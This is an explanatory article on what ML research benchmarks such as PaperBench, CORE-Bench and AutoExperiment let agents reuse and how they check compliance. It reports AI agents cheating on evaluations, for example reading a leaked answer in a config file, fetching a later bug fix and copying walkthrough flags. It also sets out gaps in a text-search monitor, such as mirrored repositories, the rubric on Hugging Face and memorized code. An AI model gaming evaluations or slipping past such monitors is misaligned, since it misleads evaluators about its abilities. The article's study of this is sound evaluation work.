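# Reuse of existing code, libraries and pretrained models in machine-learning research benchmarks

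## What can be reused in machine-learning research, and what the benchmarks test

Machine-learning research benchmarks are sets of tasks that measure how well an AI system does the work of a machine-learning researcher, such as rebuilding a published experiment or training a model to predict well on unseen data. Human researchers usually do this work by installing software packages, copying code from earlier projects and downloading models that somebody else has trained. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigour in machine learning and noted the field's large open-source culture, which makes it much easier to check a result with existing code than to rebuild it.

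Many benchmarks forbid some of this reuse, but the rules differ, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was allowed to reuse.

### How a benchmark runs an agent

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by running commands, writing files and, where the rules allow, browsing the web. The model itself only produces text. A program called the scaffold turns that text into actions, returns their output to the model and stops the run when time is up. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, explains that testing an agent therefore means testing the model and scaffold together.

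The guide also defines most of the common terms. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and a criterion for success. Each attempt is a trial, and evaluators run several because the model's behavior varies between them. The transcript records everything the agent did. The outcome is the state of the environment when the agent stopped, which may not match what the agent claims. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the trial using the transcript and outcome.

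*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, gives an agent a machine-learning paper, clarifications from the paper's authors and an instruction to reproduce the paper's results. The agent works in a container (a sealed-off software environment) with one graphics processor and an internet connection. It can use a command line, a Python interpreter, a web browser and a tool for reading long files. In their main experiment, Starace and colleagues limited each run to 12 hours, though the benchmark itself sets no limit. They then ran the agent's code on a fresh machine so that numbers the agent had typed in could not be mistaken for numbers the code had computed. A second language model graded the result against a long list of weighted requirements.

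A grader like this reads the finished code and its results, which usually don't show whether the agent wrote a file or copied it. A benchmark with rules about copying therefore also needs a log audit, in which a text search, a language model or a person checks the transcript after the run.

### What an agent can reuse

PaperBench, for example, includes *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, a 2024 paper by Kevin Frans and colleagues. The paper describes a way to train a system that can take on new goals without further training. Part of the method is implicit Q-learning, an older algorithm from a different paper.

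An agent rebuilding this work will first install a library, a general-purpose package such as PyTorch that supplies the building blocks of neural networks. Nobody expects a researcher to write these by hand. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) that installing packages was the most common use of the internet in its agent evaluations.

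The agent could also reuse other people's research code. For example, it could copy and adapt a public implementation of implicit Q-learning. Such code is narrower than a library because its writers built it for one set of experiments, but it does not contain the new method that the task is about.

The code that Frans and colleagues wrote for their own paper is the closest thing to a reference solution. However, Starace and colleagues found that authors' repositories are often incomplete or contain bugs, and none of them includes the single script that PaperBench requires for running everything.

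Third parties also publish solutions. Someone may have reimplemented the paper independently and put the code online, or a former competitor may have posted a winning entry on a site such as Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests. Such a solution gives an agent as much of the answer as the authors' repository does, and sometimes more, because whoever wrote it was doing the same task.

The reusable part of a pretrained model is not code but a file of numbers, called weights, produced by somebody else's training run. Starace and colleagues give the example of a requirement to fine-tune GPT-2 XL, a language model whose weights OpenAI published in 2019. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, so the experiment starts from the downloaded model. In a task that asks the agent to train a model, however, downloading one that already does the job would be a shortcut.

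Finally, an earlier run may leave behind files such as saved weights, logs and tables of results. Some benchmarks provide these deliberately. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can run the published code of scientific papers. At the easiest of its three levels, the agent receives the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the right figures in it. Files can also be left in accidentally. CAISI discovered that a configuration file in one of its hacking tests contained the secret answer, and that agents had found it.

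These kinds overlap, because what a file counts as depends on the task. CAISI's transcripts include an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair old bugs in open-source software. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install libraries. OpenAI's model o3 used the ordinary installer to fetch the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, and read the maintainers' fix there.

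### Replication and reproduction

PaperBench uses "replicate" to mean obtaining a paper's results with newly written code. CORE-Bench uses "reproduce" to mean obtaining them using the code and data that the paper's authors provide. PaperBench also uses the word "reproduction", but for re-running the agent's own code on a fresh machine.

Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces the computing sense of "reproduce" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who meant running the same software on the same data and held that "a clerk can do it". Experimental scientists already used the word differently. For an analytical chemist, reproducibility is how closely measurements agree when different people take them in different laboratories. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, tried to follow the experimental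 tradition, but its definitions reversed Claerbout's. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" but left the old badges as they were, so "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 means what "Results Reproduced" means on a paper from 2021.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), draw the line somewhere else. They test agents on social-science papers and adopt a framework by Dreber and Johannesson in which the data decide the matter. Work on the original data is reproduction, and replication requires new data. They then divide reproduction into three types:

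1. running the authors' code again on the same data;
2. writing new code from the paper's description and applying it to the same data;
3. checking whether the result survives other reasonable choices of analysis on the same data.

Their own agents do the second. PaperBench's agents also write new code from a description, and Starace and colleagues call it replication.

| Usage | Running the authors' code | Writing new code from the paper |
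|---|---|---|
| Claerbout, as Plesser reports him | reproducing | replicating |
| ACM badges up to 14 May 2020 | replicated | reproduced |
| ACM badges since then | reproduced | replicated |
| Raff and colleagues | reproducibility | replicability |
| Kohler and colleagues | reproducibility, first type | reproducibility, second type, if the data are the same |

The two activities require different skills. Many published repositories are hard to run because authors don't say which library versions they used or because old libraries don't work on new hardware. Siegel and colleagues reviewed a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. Of 28 papers that came with code and data, the volunteers could completely reproduce 18. Running someone else's code therefore does test an agent, mainly on whether it can persist through installation problems and find the right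 experiment in an unfamiliar project.

Writing the code from scratch tests whether the agent understood the method. It also tests the paper, since even a competent reader will fail if the description leaves out a crucial setting. Starace and colleagues try to remove that second factor with their sheet of clarifications, while Kohler and colleagues want to study it. They argue that publications communicate research, and that it is an open question whether the text is enough without the code. To test this fairly, they also had to hide the published results, because in early versions of their set-up agents that could see the results often copied them.

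### Breaking a rule and defeating the measurement

An agent can break a rule without spoiling the measurement, or the reverse. CAISI came across both when it searched its old transcripts for cheating in 2025.

In CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. CAISI's instructions originally limited agents to the information and files provided, which ruled out downloading the software's source code to study it. CAISI considered such downloads reasonable and realistic, since human security researchers often do the same, so it rewrote the instructions to permit them. Agents were still not allowed to use analyses of the flaw or ready-made attack code.

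Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, each with a secret string to find. Some agents found a walkthrough online and submitted the string from it. CAISI counted this as cheating, although it had never told the agents to avoid online walkthroughs.

The definition behind these verdicts comes from Hamin and Edelman, two authors at CAISI. A model cheats when it exploits "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish two forms. In solution contamination the agent gets hold of information that improperly reveals the answer, as with the walkthroughs. In grader gaming it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the job, for instance by switching off the check that a repair was supposed to pass. (Plain "contamination" usually refers to something that happened earlier: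 the model saw the solution or the test data in training, which no restriction on browsing can undo.)

NIST's definition depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was unwelcome. The definition uses intent because, if agents can reach a high score by a route the evaluator did not foresee, the score no longer predicts how they will do elsewhere. Comparisons also become unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that does not.

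This seems right, but it relies heavily on an intention that the evaluator may never have written down. CAISI found from reading transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about which was preferred. CAISI advises evaluators to include in the instructions all the rules they mean to enforce, and no others. Graders can also mark a good solution as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

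CAISI describes solution contamination as access to information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond "what would be available in the realistic setting". In bug repair, a later fix meets both conditions, because a programmer facing a new bug could not look it up. In machine-learning research, a published paper's repository may meet only the first, because it is on the open web and any researcher who wanted the results would download it. If the evaluator intends to measure what an agent can do without the repository, using it defeats the measurement, but realism is not a reason to ban it.

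### Cloning a repository in three settings

An agent can copy the code from a paper's repository to its own machine by running `git clone` with the repository's address, which usually takes seconds.

PaperBench's rules bar the agent from using or even viewing the original authors' code. Starace and colleagues want to test whether agents can write and run complex experiments from scratch, and an agent that submits the authors' files gives no evidence that it can write the code itself.

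In CORE-Bench, the repository is already in the agent's working folder, so the agent doesn't need to clone it. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code and a file of instructions, and it must install the code's dependencies, work out the right command, run it and answer questions about the output. Writing its own code instead would be a mistake, because Siegel and colleagues compare its answers with those they obtained by running the repository themselves. They say they are testing the result of running the code, not the correctness of the paper, so the expected answers include the effects of any bugs in the original code.

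In a laboratory, the same agent might help a team compare its new method with the one in the paper. Siegel and colleagues observe that new research often requires earlier results as a baseline. The obvious way to get them is to run the original code. If the team reimplemented the old method, readers might suspect that the new one won only because the reimplementation was poor. The team may also want to run the old code on its own data, which Raff and colleagues call adaptability and consider badly neglected in the study of rigour. Plesser argues more generally for keeping published code available, because others can build on it if it runs and look for the error in it if it fails. The team has to respect the licence and credit the authors, but otherwise has no reason to stop the agent from reusing the code.

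Each setting involves the same code and requires the same skill to get it running. Searching the logs for the repository's name would find a match in every one of these transcripts, but the run would lose its score only under PaperBench's rules.

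## PaperBench: the authors' repository is forbidden, the rest of the web is open

PaperBench is a good benchmark to start with because OpenAI published its rule against copying, the method for checking compliance and the scores of most runs. Starace and colleagues built it from 20 Spotlight and Oral papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which gives those labels to the submissions it rates most highly.

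Starace and colleagues first excluded papers that are purely theoretical, need several machines, depend on closed models such as GPT-4, or mainly introduce a software library. They also required a paper's dependencies to be easy to obtain. As a result, an agent can rebuild the remaining papers on one machine from publicly available components. They then asked 42 authors to help write the grading criteria, and 20 agreed.

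The agent must submit a code repository with a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs all the experiments. Starace and colleagues copied each repository to a fresh machine with one GPU and let the script run for up to 12 hours. The scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which is very short for experiments that involve training models and suggests that the agents had got little of each paper working.

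### From 8,316 requirements to one score

An author of each paper helped write its rubric, a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the agent reproduce the paper's core contributions. Each requirement is split into narrower ones until an expert who knows the paper could check a single one in less than 15 minutes. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 of these narrowest requirements, called leaves. One leaf for the paper by Frans and colleagues requires the agent's code to sort each reward that a network takes in into one of 32 bins, by rescaling the reward to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. The agent doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what matters.

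A language model acting as judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. Every requirement also has a weight, which expresses how important it is compared with the others under the same parent, regardless of how hard it is. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

score of parent = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is a child's score and w is its weight. Suppose a rubric had two main branches, method with weight 3 and data with weight 1. An agent that earned half of the method branch and all of the data branch would score (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%.

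PaperBench's headline score is the unweighted average of its 20 papers' scores, so the number of leaves in a paper's rubric doesn't affect that paper's weight. The rubric for a paper on physics-informed neural networks has 1,963 leaves and the one for a paper on stochastic interpolants has 69, but each paper's score counts for a twentieth of the average.

The leaves come in three types, which Starace and colleagues grade from different evidence:

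| Type | What the judge decides | Leaves | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | Best human attempts, 3 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | whether the source code contains a correct implementation | 3,674 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| Execution | whether `reproduce.sh` carried out a given step | 4,076 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| Result Match | whether the output agrees with the paper's result | 566 | 0.7% | 8.9% |

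Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best agent in the main experiment, with an average score of 21.0%. Nearly all of its points came from code that the judge read and accepted, and very few came from code that ran and produced the right result. Copied code would therefore earn points in the category where agents already earn most of theirs.

OpenAI also offers a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the Code Development leaves and does not run the submission. It needs no GPU and cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. Starace and colleagues found that o1's results on the two versions correlated only weakly (r = 0.48) and recommend Code-Dev as a noisy first indication.

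### What the agent may not use

The agent's instructions allow it to browse the web and use what it finds, but it "must not look at or use the paper's codebase" or anything listed in `blacklist.txt`. The instructions describe doing so as cheating. Each paper's blacklist contains the authors' repository and any other online replications.

Agents may not always have been able to look up the blacklist. When Starace and colleagues describe the agent's working folder, they mention the paper, the clarifications and the instructions, but no blacklist file. An agent without the file would still know that the paper's own code was forbidden, but it would have to guess which third-party sites were.

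The ban on the authors' repository limits the test to work done from scratch. Starace and colleagues add that earlier benchmarking, such as CORE-Bench, already covers the use of existing research code.

The agent can install packages and use other people's research code from sites that aren't on the benchmark's blacklist. Starace and colleagues gave their agents keys for Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and pretrained models, and for OpenAI's paid models, with $1,000 of credit. They ask other developers to supply such keys too, because they don't want to test whether an agent can open online accounts. The benchmark sets no limit on time or computing power, but they ask evaluators to report what they used.

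An agent working on the paper by Frans and colleagues may therefore copy a public implementation of implicit Q-learning. The published rules also don't prohibit sending the paper to another language model through one of the paid services and asking it for the code.

Human participants had the same freedom. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. The participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot but could not consult the blacklisted sites. "From scratch" in PaperBench thus means without the paper's own code or a replication of it, and a participant could have had an assistant write much of the program. On the three papers where work continued to 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

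This makes the comparison with humans fairly realistic, since researchers do use such assistants, but it also leaves a gap in enforcement. The participants worked part-time over several weeks and recorded their hours on a timesheet. Starace and colleagues describe no search of browsing histories, so they presumably relied on the participants' honesty.

### Searching the logs

PaperBench doesn't block the forbidden sites, as some later benchmarks do. An agent can open the authors' repository, and the evaluator finds out afterwards.

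Starace and colleagues check for violations with a simple monitor that searches the agent's log for blacklisted addresses and saves each one it finds with a few surrounding lines. A person then reads each passage and decides whether the agent used the forbidden resource. If it did, the run's score becomes 0.

The human review is necessary because a forbidden address can appear in a log even if the agent never visited it. Machine-learning papers often print a link to their own repository, so an agent can trigger a match just by reading the paper it has to replicate. The address can also appear in search results that the agent doesn't open. Starace and colleagues report only the confirmed cases, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

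The same check appears in the unfinished version of PaperBench in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of ready-to-run benchmarks. Its *PaperBench Scoring Design* makes the blacklist monitor one of three scoring components, along with the re-run on a fresh machine and the judge. The developers of this version copied the agent's instructions in December 2025 from Starace and colleagues' OpenAI repository.

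### Ten disqualified runs

Starace and colleagues made 646 runs for their results and disqualified 10 of them, about 1.5%. They published individual scores for 539 runs and marked the disqualified ones with an asterisk. All ten marks are in those tables:

| Model | Average score with BasicAgent | Runs with published scores | Disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | 59 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | 60 | 3 |
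| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 60 | 1 |
| o1 | 13.2% | 120 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 120 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 120 | 0 |

BasicAgent is the scaffold from the main experiment, in which the model can end its run at any time. The last three models have twice as many runs because Starace and colleagues also tested them with IterativeAgent, a scaffold that keeps the model working until time runs out. IterativeAgent raised o1's average to 24.4% and lowered Claude's to 16.1%. All ten disqualified runs used BasicAgent, but this doesn't show that the scaffold was to blame, because o1, o3-mini and Claude, the three models tested with both scaffolds, had no disqualified runs with either.

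The cases cluster by paper. Three concern the paper by Frans and colleagues, and three concern another reinforcement-learning paper, on what models forget during fine-tuning. Gemini accounts for two of the three cases on each, so its six cases are weaker evidence about Gemini than six cases on six different papers would be. Something about these two papers may have led agents to the repository, perhaps that it was easy to find. An agent that searches the web for a method by name is likely to find the authors' code near the top of the results.

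The counts don't show why agents broke the rule. An agent may have forgotten it after hours of work, failed to recognise the site as forbidden, or broken it knowingly. The counts also don't show how much the agents copied, because the rule covers looking as well as copying. Disqualification has no simple link with ability either, since o3-mini had the lowest average score and no disqualified runs. The results date from early 2025, and developers have replaced the models several times since, so the rates are no guide to what current agents do.

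A disqualification can change a paper's score considerably. GPT-4o made three runs on a paper about adaptive pruning, a way of shrinking a language model while fine-tuning it. The disqualified run counts as 0, and the other two scored 0.027 and 0.193. The published mean is 0.073, whereas the mean of the two permitted runs is 0.110. Excluding the disqualified run would raise GPT-4o's average across all 20 papers only from 4.1% to 4.3%.

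There is something to be said for both ways of counting. A zero is a poor estimate of what GPT-4o could have done on this paper if it had followed the rule, and the average can't show the difference between breaking the rule and failing. GPT-4o also scored 0.000 in 14 runs that nobody disqualified. But if evaluators dropped disqualified runs, an agent that turned to the repository only when it was stuck would lose its worst attempts from the average and appear better than it is. The asterisks let readers calculate both figures. (They also expose a misprint. Gemini's three runs on the paper by Frans and colleagues count as 0, 0 and 0.007, but the mean printed beside them is 0.061.)

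### What a text search misses

The rule forbids the paper's codebase wherever it is hosted, but the monitor can only match addresses on its list, so an agent could use a copy at another address without being flagged. The list can also go out of date. Since OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025, other people have had reason to post their own attempts at its 20 papers online, and a list made before then would not include them.

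Starace and colleagues describe a blacklist that covers code but not grading criteria. They keep the rubric from the agent so that it can't tailor its work to the requirements. However, the benchmark's paper files, including the rubrics, are now on Hugging Face, and agents normally have a key for that site. An agent that found the rubric would know every leaf the judge would check, and a search for the addresses of code repositories would not show that the agent had found it.

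When a model recalls code from training, there is no web address to check. The original code for almost all of the 20 papers is online, and a model whose training data included it may be able to write parts of it from memory. In 2025 Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for this to affect the models they tested, but they warned that it might affect later ones. That warning matters much more for models released in 2026, because their developers could have collected training data long after the repositories appeared.

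Comparing an agent's files with the authors' files would be a more direct test. Long identical passages, the same odd variable names or the same bugs would be hard to explain unless the agent had seen the authors' code. The test would be imperfect, because two programmers following the same paper will write some short functions almost identically, and a model can rewrite copied code so that it no longer matches. It also couldn't distinguish copying during the run, which breaks the rule, from recalling code seen in training, which doesn't. Starace and colleagues report no comparison of this kind.

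### What the authors' repository would be worth

Starace and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the original repositories to earn full marks, because they have gaps and bugs and lack a `reproduce.sh` script. A submission without that script scores 0 on every Execution and Result Match leaf.

This is only partly reassuring, because the footnote is about repositories as their authors left them. An agent could clone one and spend its time adding the script and the missing experiments. Starace and colleagues did something similar when they modified the original authors' code to make some of the expert-graded submissions they used to check the judge's accuracy. They don't publish a score for any unmodified repository, so it is unclear how much an agent would gain from copying one.

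In Code-Dev, the missing script does not lower the score, because the judge only reads the source code. Gaps and bugs in the original repository would still lower it, but copying should earn a higher score here than in the full benchmark. The re-run on a fresh machine does not prevent copying in either version. It catches results that the agent typed in by hand, but copied code passes it as easily as code the agent wrote itself.

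A score of 100% means that a submission meets every requirement in the rubric, which the original researchers' published code may not do. An agent can therefore outscore that code with a more complete and tidier submission, without knowing more about the method than the researchers did.

### Does an imported method earn the point?

Starace and colleagues allow packages but don't say how the judge should treat a method that the agent imported rather than wrote. For example, one rubric leaf for the paper by Frans and colleagues requires a policy based on implicit Q-learning. An agent could write the algorithm, copy it from a public repository or install a library that contains it.

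For a Code Development leaf, the judge decides whether the submission's source code contains a correct implementation. The grading program first removes folders that don't hold the agent's own source code, such as `venv`, where Python projects usually keep installed packages. The judge then reads the most relevant remaining files, as many as fit into its context. It therefore sees the lines that import and call a library, but not the library's code.

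For ordinary building blocks this makes no difference, and an agent can hardly meet some leaves without someone else's software. One requires code that generates predictions with BART0, a published language model. The outcome is less clear when the imported part is the thing the leaf names. A judge that knew the library would probably accept a correct call. But the judge is instructed to be strict and to treat anything missing from the files as something the agent failed to produce, so it could reject the same call.

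Starace and colleagues compared the judge with human graders using the F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly awarded and wrongly withheld points and has a maximum of 1. The judge scored 0.94 on Result Match leaves but only 0.72 on Code Development leaves. The paper doesn't report a separate score for imported methods, so these results don't show how accurately the judge grades them.

If the agent copies a function into its own repository instead, the file counts as the agent's source code and the judge can read all of it. Copying a permitted implementation may therefore be a safer way to earn the point than importing one, even though most programmers would consider the import better practice.

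If a popular library includes the new method from one of the 20 papers, an agent could install it with a single command and get the core of the solution without visiting a blacklisted site. Excluding papers that introduce a library doesn't prevent this, since other developers can add a paper's method to an existing library later.

### Supplying code from other papers

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) measures how much an agent gains from permitted code. It introduces executable knowledge graphs (xKG), a database that links techniques from research papers to working code for them. The researchers built xKG for the PaperBench papers and gave it to several agents.

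The system first used o4-mini, an OpenAI language model, to identify the main techniques in each target paper. It then collected ten related papers, some from the target's references and others from a web search for the techniques, and discarded those without an official repository. The finished database contained 42 papers. For each technique, o4-mini found the relevant code and rewrote it as a small module with documentation and a test, repeating this until the module ran. Only 52% of the modules ran at first, but all of them did in the end. A final filter removed techniques without any matching code.

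While planning, an agent retrieves a code-free outline of the target paper's techniques from the database. While programming, it requests techniques together with their modules, and o4-mini removes the irrelevant ones.

The developers say that they excluded every repository on PaperBench's blacklists. Their agents therefore follow the rule as written, and probably its purpose too, since they still have to put together the new method themselves. However, a web search for a paper's techniques can return later work that builds on that paper, and the later work's repository may contain parts of the original code. The blacklist would not cover that repository unless it counted as a replication.

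The tests used Code-Dev on five papers, and the developers report the best of three runs for each:

| Scaffold and model | Average without xKG | Average with xKG | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent, o3-mini | 17.89 | 24.57 | 6.68 |
| IterativeAgent, o3-mini | 24.60 | 31.91 | 7.31 |
| IterativeAgent, DeepSeek-R1 | 27.02 | 35.22 | 8.20 |
| PaperCoder, o3-mini | 42.31 | 53.21 | 10.90 |
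| PaperCoder, DeepSeek-R1 | 52.23 | 60.34 | 8.11 |

PaperCoder is a scaffold designed to turn papers into repositories. The choice of scaffold affected scores more than the database did. Replacing BasicAgent with PaperCoder raised o3-mini's score from 17.89 to 42.31 without any added code.

The database's effect varies widely between papers. With BasicAgent and o3-mini, the score on a paper about how training reduces toxic language rose by 24.26 points. This paper accounts for almost three quarters of the average gain. On the paper by Frans and colleagues, the score fell by 0.15 points. The results are also unstable. With PaperCoder, on a paper about simulation-based inference, the database lowered o3-mini's score by 0.40 points and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 21.85.

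Some of this is probably chance, because runs with the same model, scaffold and paper can differ widely. In the original PaperBench results, o3-mini with IterativeAgent scored 0.680, 0.542 and 0.144 on three attempts at one paper. Taking the best of three makes a comparison sensitive to a single lucky run. Still, the average rose in all five rows, so the database probably helps, though exactly how much is uncertain.

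It is less clear that the code produces the gain. The developers removed one part of the database at a time, using PaperCoder and o3-mini. Removing the code modules lowered the score the most, from 53.21 to 48.65, and they conclude that executable code is the most important component. But 48.65 is still 6.34 points above the score without the database, so more than half of the gain remained when the agent had only descriptions of the techniques and an outline of the paper. Part of what the agents lacked was an explanation of the method, and a rule about copying code would not affect that.

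The quality of the selection also mattered. Even unedited snippets improved the results, but snippets that o4-mini had rewritten and not checked for relevance did not. The developers found that tidy code for a similar but wrong technique misled the agents. People copying from GitHub face the same problem, because code that looks right is easy to find, but recognising whether it does what the paper describes takes skill.

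PaperBench forbids agents from using the original paper's repository but leaves the rest of the web open, so two agents can follow the same rule and get very different amounts of help. An agent that finds good code from related papers can outscore one that writes everything itself, though both scores count as replication from scratch.

### Scores in 2026

PaperBench scores have risen substantially since 2025. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported a score of 93.0 for Qwen3.8-Max. In the same comparison, it reported 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 for Claude Fable 5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 64.8 for the earlier Qwen3.7-Max.

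These are Code-Dev scores, so nobody ran the agents' code to see whether it reproduced the paper's results. The 93.0 therefore can't be compared with the 21.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on the full benchmark. Qwen used BasicAgent with a 12-hour limit and Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, and averaged three runs. The closest comparison from 2025 is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, but that score used IterativeAgent and o3-mini as judge. Changing the judge alone could shift the scores somewhat, but hardly by 50 points, so most of the rise must have come from the agents' submissions.

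The Qwen team doesn't mention the blacklist, a monitor or any disqualified runs for PaperBench. It may have run the standard monitor and found nothing, or it may not have checked. For NL2Repo-Bench, another benchmark in the same table, the team blocked commands such as `pip install` and `git clone` from accessing the repository in question. It said this was to prevent reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task.

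The omission matters more at a score of 93 than it would have at 21. Scores this high might reflect real skill at turning papers into code, which is plausible given the same models' gains on other programming benchmarks. Memorized repositories, a lenient judge or the use of forbidden websites might also have raised the scores. These explanations can't be separated using the published figures. All four leading models had the same kind of access to old repositories through their training, so even the ranking may depend partly on how much each one memorized.

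Independent evaluators had not confirmed the figure when Qwen announced it, and The Decoder (2026), an AI news site, reports that the results came from the company's internal runs. It also describes a demonstration that resembles the full PaperBench task more closely than Code-Dev does. Qwen gave the model a paper on selecting training data for language models, without any starter code. Over about five days the model wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and, according to Qwen, reproduced all six of the paper's main results. It then tested 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics test. If that account is accurate, the model did much more than write plausible code, although the demonstration covered only one paper, which Qwen chose.

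## How much of the original code the agent receives: AutoExperiment, CORE-Bench and later replication tests

PaperBench gives an agent a paper without the authors' code, but other tests provide more. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) sort replication benchmarks by how much of the original work the agent receives. At one end, the agent gets a finished reproduction and only has to grade it. Next come tests that supply the authors' code to run, then those that supply the code with parts missing, and finally those that supply little more than the paper. Falck and colleagues say that giving the agent more makes the result easier to check but makes the test less like replication.

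### CORE-Bench: all of the code

Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Bench from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, with three difficulty levels per paper, for a total of 270 tasks. At the hardest level, the agent receives only the code and instructions. At the middle level, it also receives a Dockerfile, a script for building the software environment, so it doesn't have to work out which packages and versions the code needs. The easiest level supplies the finished output.

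The best agent tested on CORE-Bench in 2024 used GPT-4o and solved about 60% of the tasks at the easiest level, 58% at the middle level and 21% at the hardest. All three levels use the same papers and questions, so the 37-point drop from the middle level to the hardest is mostly due to the missing setup instructions. The code was of limited use to these agents unless someone had also prepared a machine that could run it.

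Those scores are now out of date. According to Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, but a researcher at the company then found problems with the test. The grader had marked 96.12 wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991, some instructions were ambiguous, and some experiments gave a different result on every run. After corrections, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. That score leaves almost no room to measure further improvement in running other people's code, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

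### AutoExperiment: the code with functions missing

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, designed AutoExperiment to cover the range between running a repository and writing one. They start from working code and remove more and more of it:

1. They chose four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. They installed each repository, ran its commands and confirmed that the results matched the paper.
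2. They picked 85 functions that carry out the core logic of the experiments, and replaced the body of each with an instruction that raises an error. They used only functions whose removal made an experiment crash. The average function is 26 lines long.
3. They deleted all numerical results from the text of the papers, so that an agent couldn't copy them.
4. The agent receives the paper, the incomplete repository, an environment with the right packages and the command that runs the experiments. It has to write the missing functions, run the command and report the numbers. It may take 50 actions, 30 minutes and $1 worth of model use.
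5. The grader compares the agent's numbers with those that the original code produces under the same command. The agent passes only if every number is within 5%.

On average, the agent must get about six experiments right in a task with one missing function and 11 to 12 in a task with five. Kim and colleagues shortened some experiments, for instance by training for fewer steps. They compared the short and full versions on 92 runs, and the verdicts nearly always matched.

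In one published run, GPT-4o had the rest of the repository and needed to write a missing function that penalises an image classifier for relying on parts of the picture outside the labelled object. It found the formula in the paper. The code gave it the function's name, a description of its inputs and output, and an existing helper that marks where the object is. GPT-4o wrote three lines of calculation and ran the experiments, which crashed because only some of the data was on the graphics processor. It fixed that with one more line and ran them again. An agent replicating the paper from scratch would first have had to write the classifier, the training loop, the data loading and the helper.

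### How success falls

| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Square of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

When five functions were missing, most models passed almost nothing. Kim and colleagues call the drop precipitous and take it as a sign that the task gets much harder as it approaches replication from scratch.

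That is probably true, but the scoring alone would produce most of this drop. An agent with a 36.5% chance of writing any one function correctly, however many others are missing, would have a 13.3% chance of getting two right (the figure in the last column) and less than a 1% chance of getting five right. For all four models, the measured rate for two functions is lower than the estimate calculated this way, but never by more than about five of the 94 tasks that Kim and colleagues ran. The results are therefore clear evidence that errors add up, but much weaker evidence that each function gets harder to write when its neighbours are missing.

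The mix of papers also changes as more functions are removed. Kim and colleagues treat every combination of functions from the same paper as a possible task, and they chose tasks for the larger settings at random. One paper, on guiding image classifiers with explanations, contributes 33 of the 85 functions. It accounts for 39% of the tasks with one function missing, but 54% of the possible pairs and 86% of the possible sets of five. If every combination was equally likely to be chosen, the results with the most functions missing come mostly from this paper.

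Even so, AutoExperiment measures the value of existing code more directly than a ban on using it does. AutoExperiment varies how much code the agent receives while keeping the command, the expected numbers and the pass mark the same. PaperBench has no matching runs in which agents may use the original repository, so nobody can compare scores with and without it.

Two smaller experiments isolate this better than the main one. In the first, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the code without the paper. With one function missing, its pass rate fell only from 35.3% to 34.1%, a difference of one task out of 85. The agents could often infer what a function should do from the surrounding code, and they tended to imitate that code more than they followed the paper. The paper mattered more as more functions were removed and less code was left to infer from. Agents without it fell behind, and with four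 functions missing they passed no tasks.

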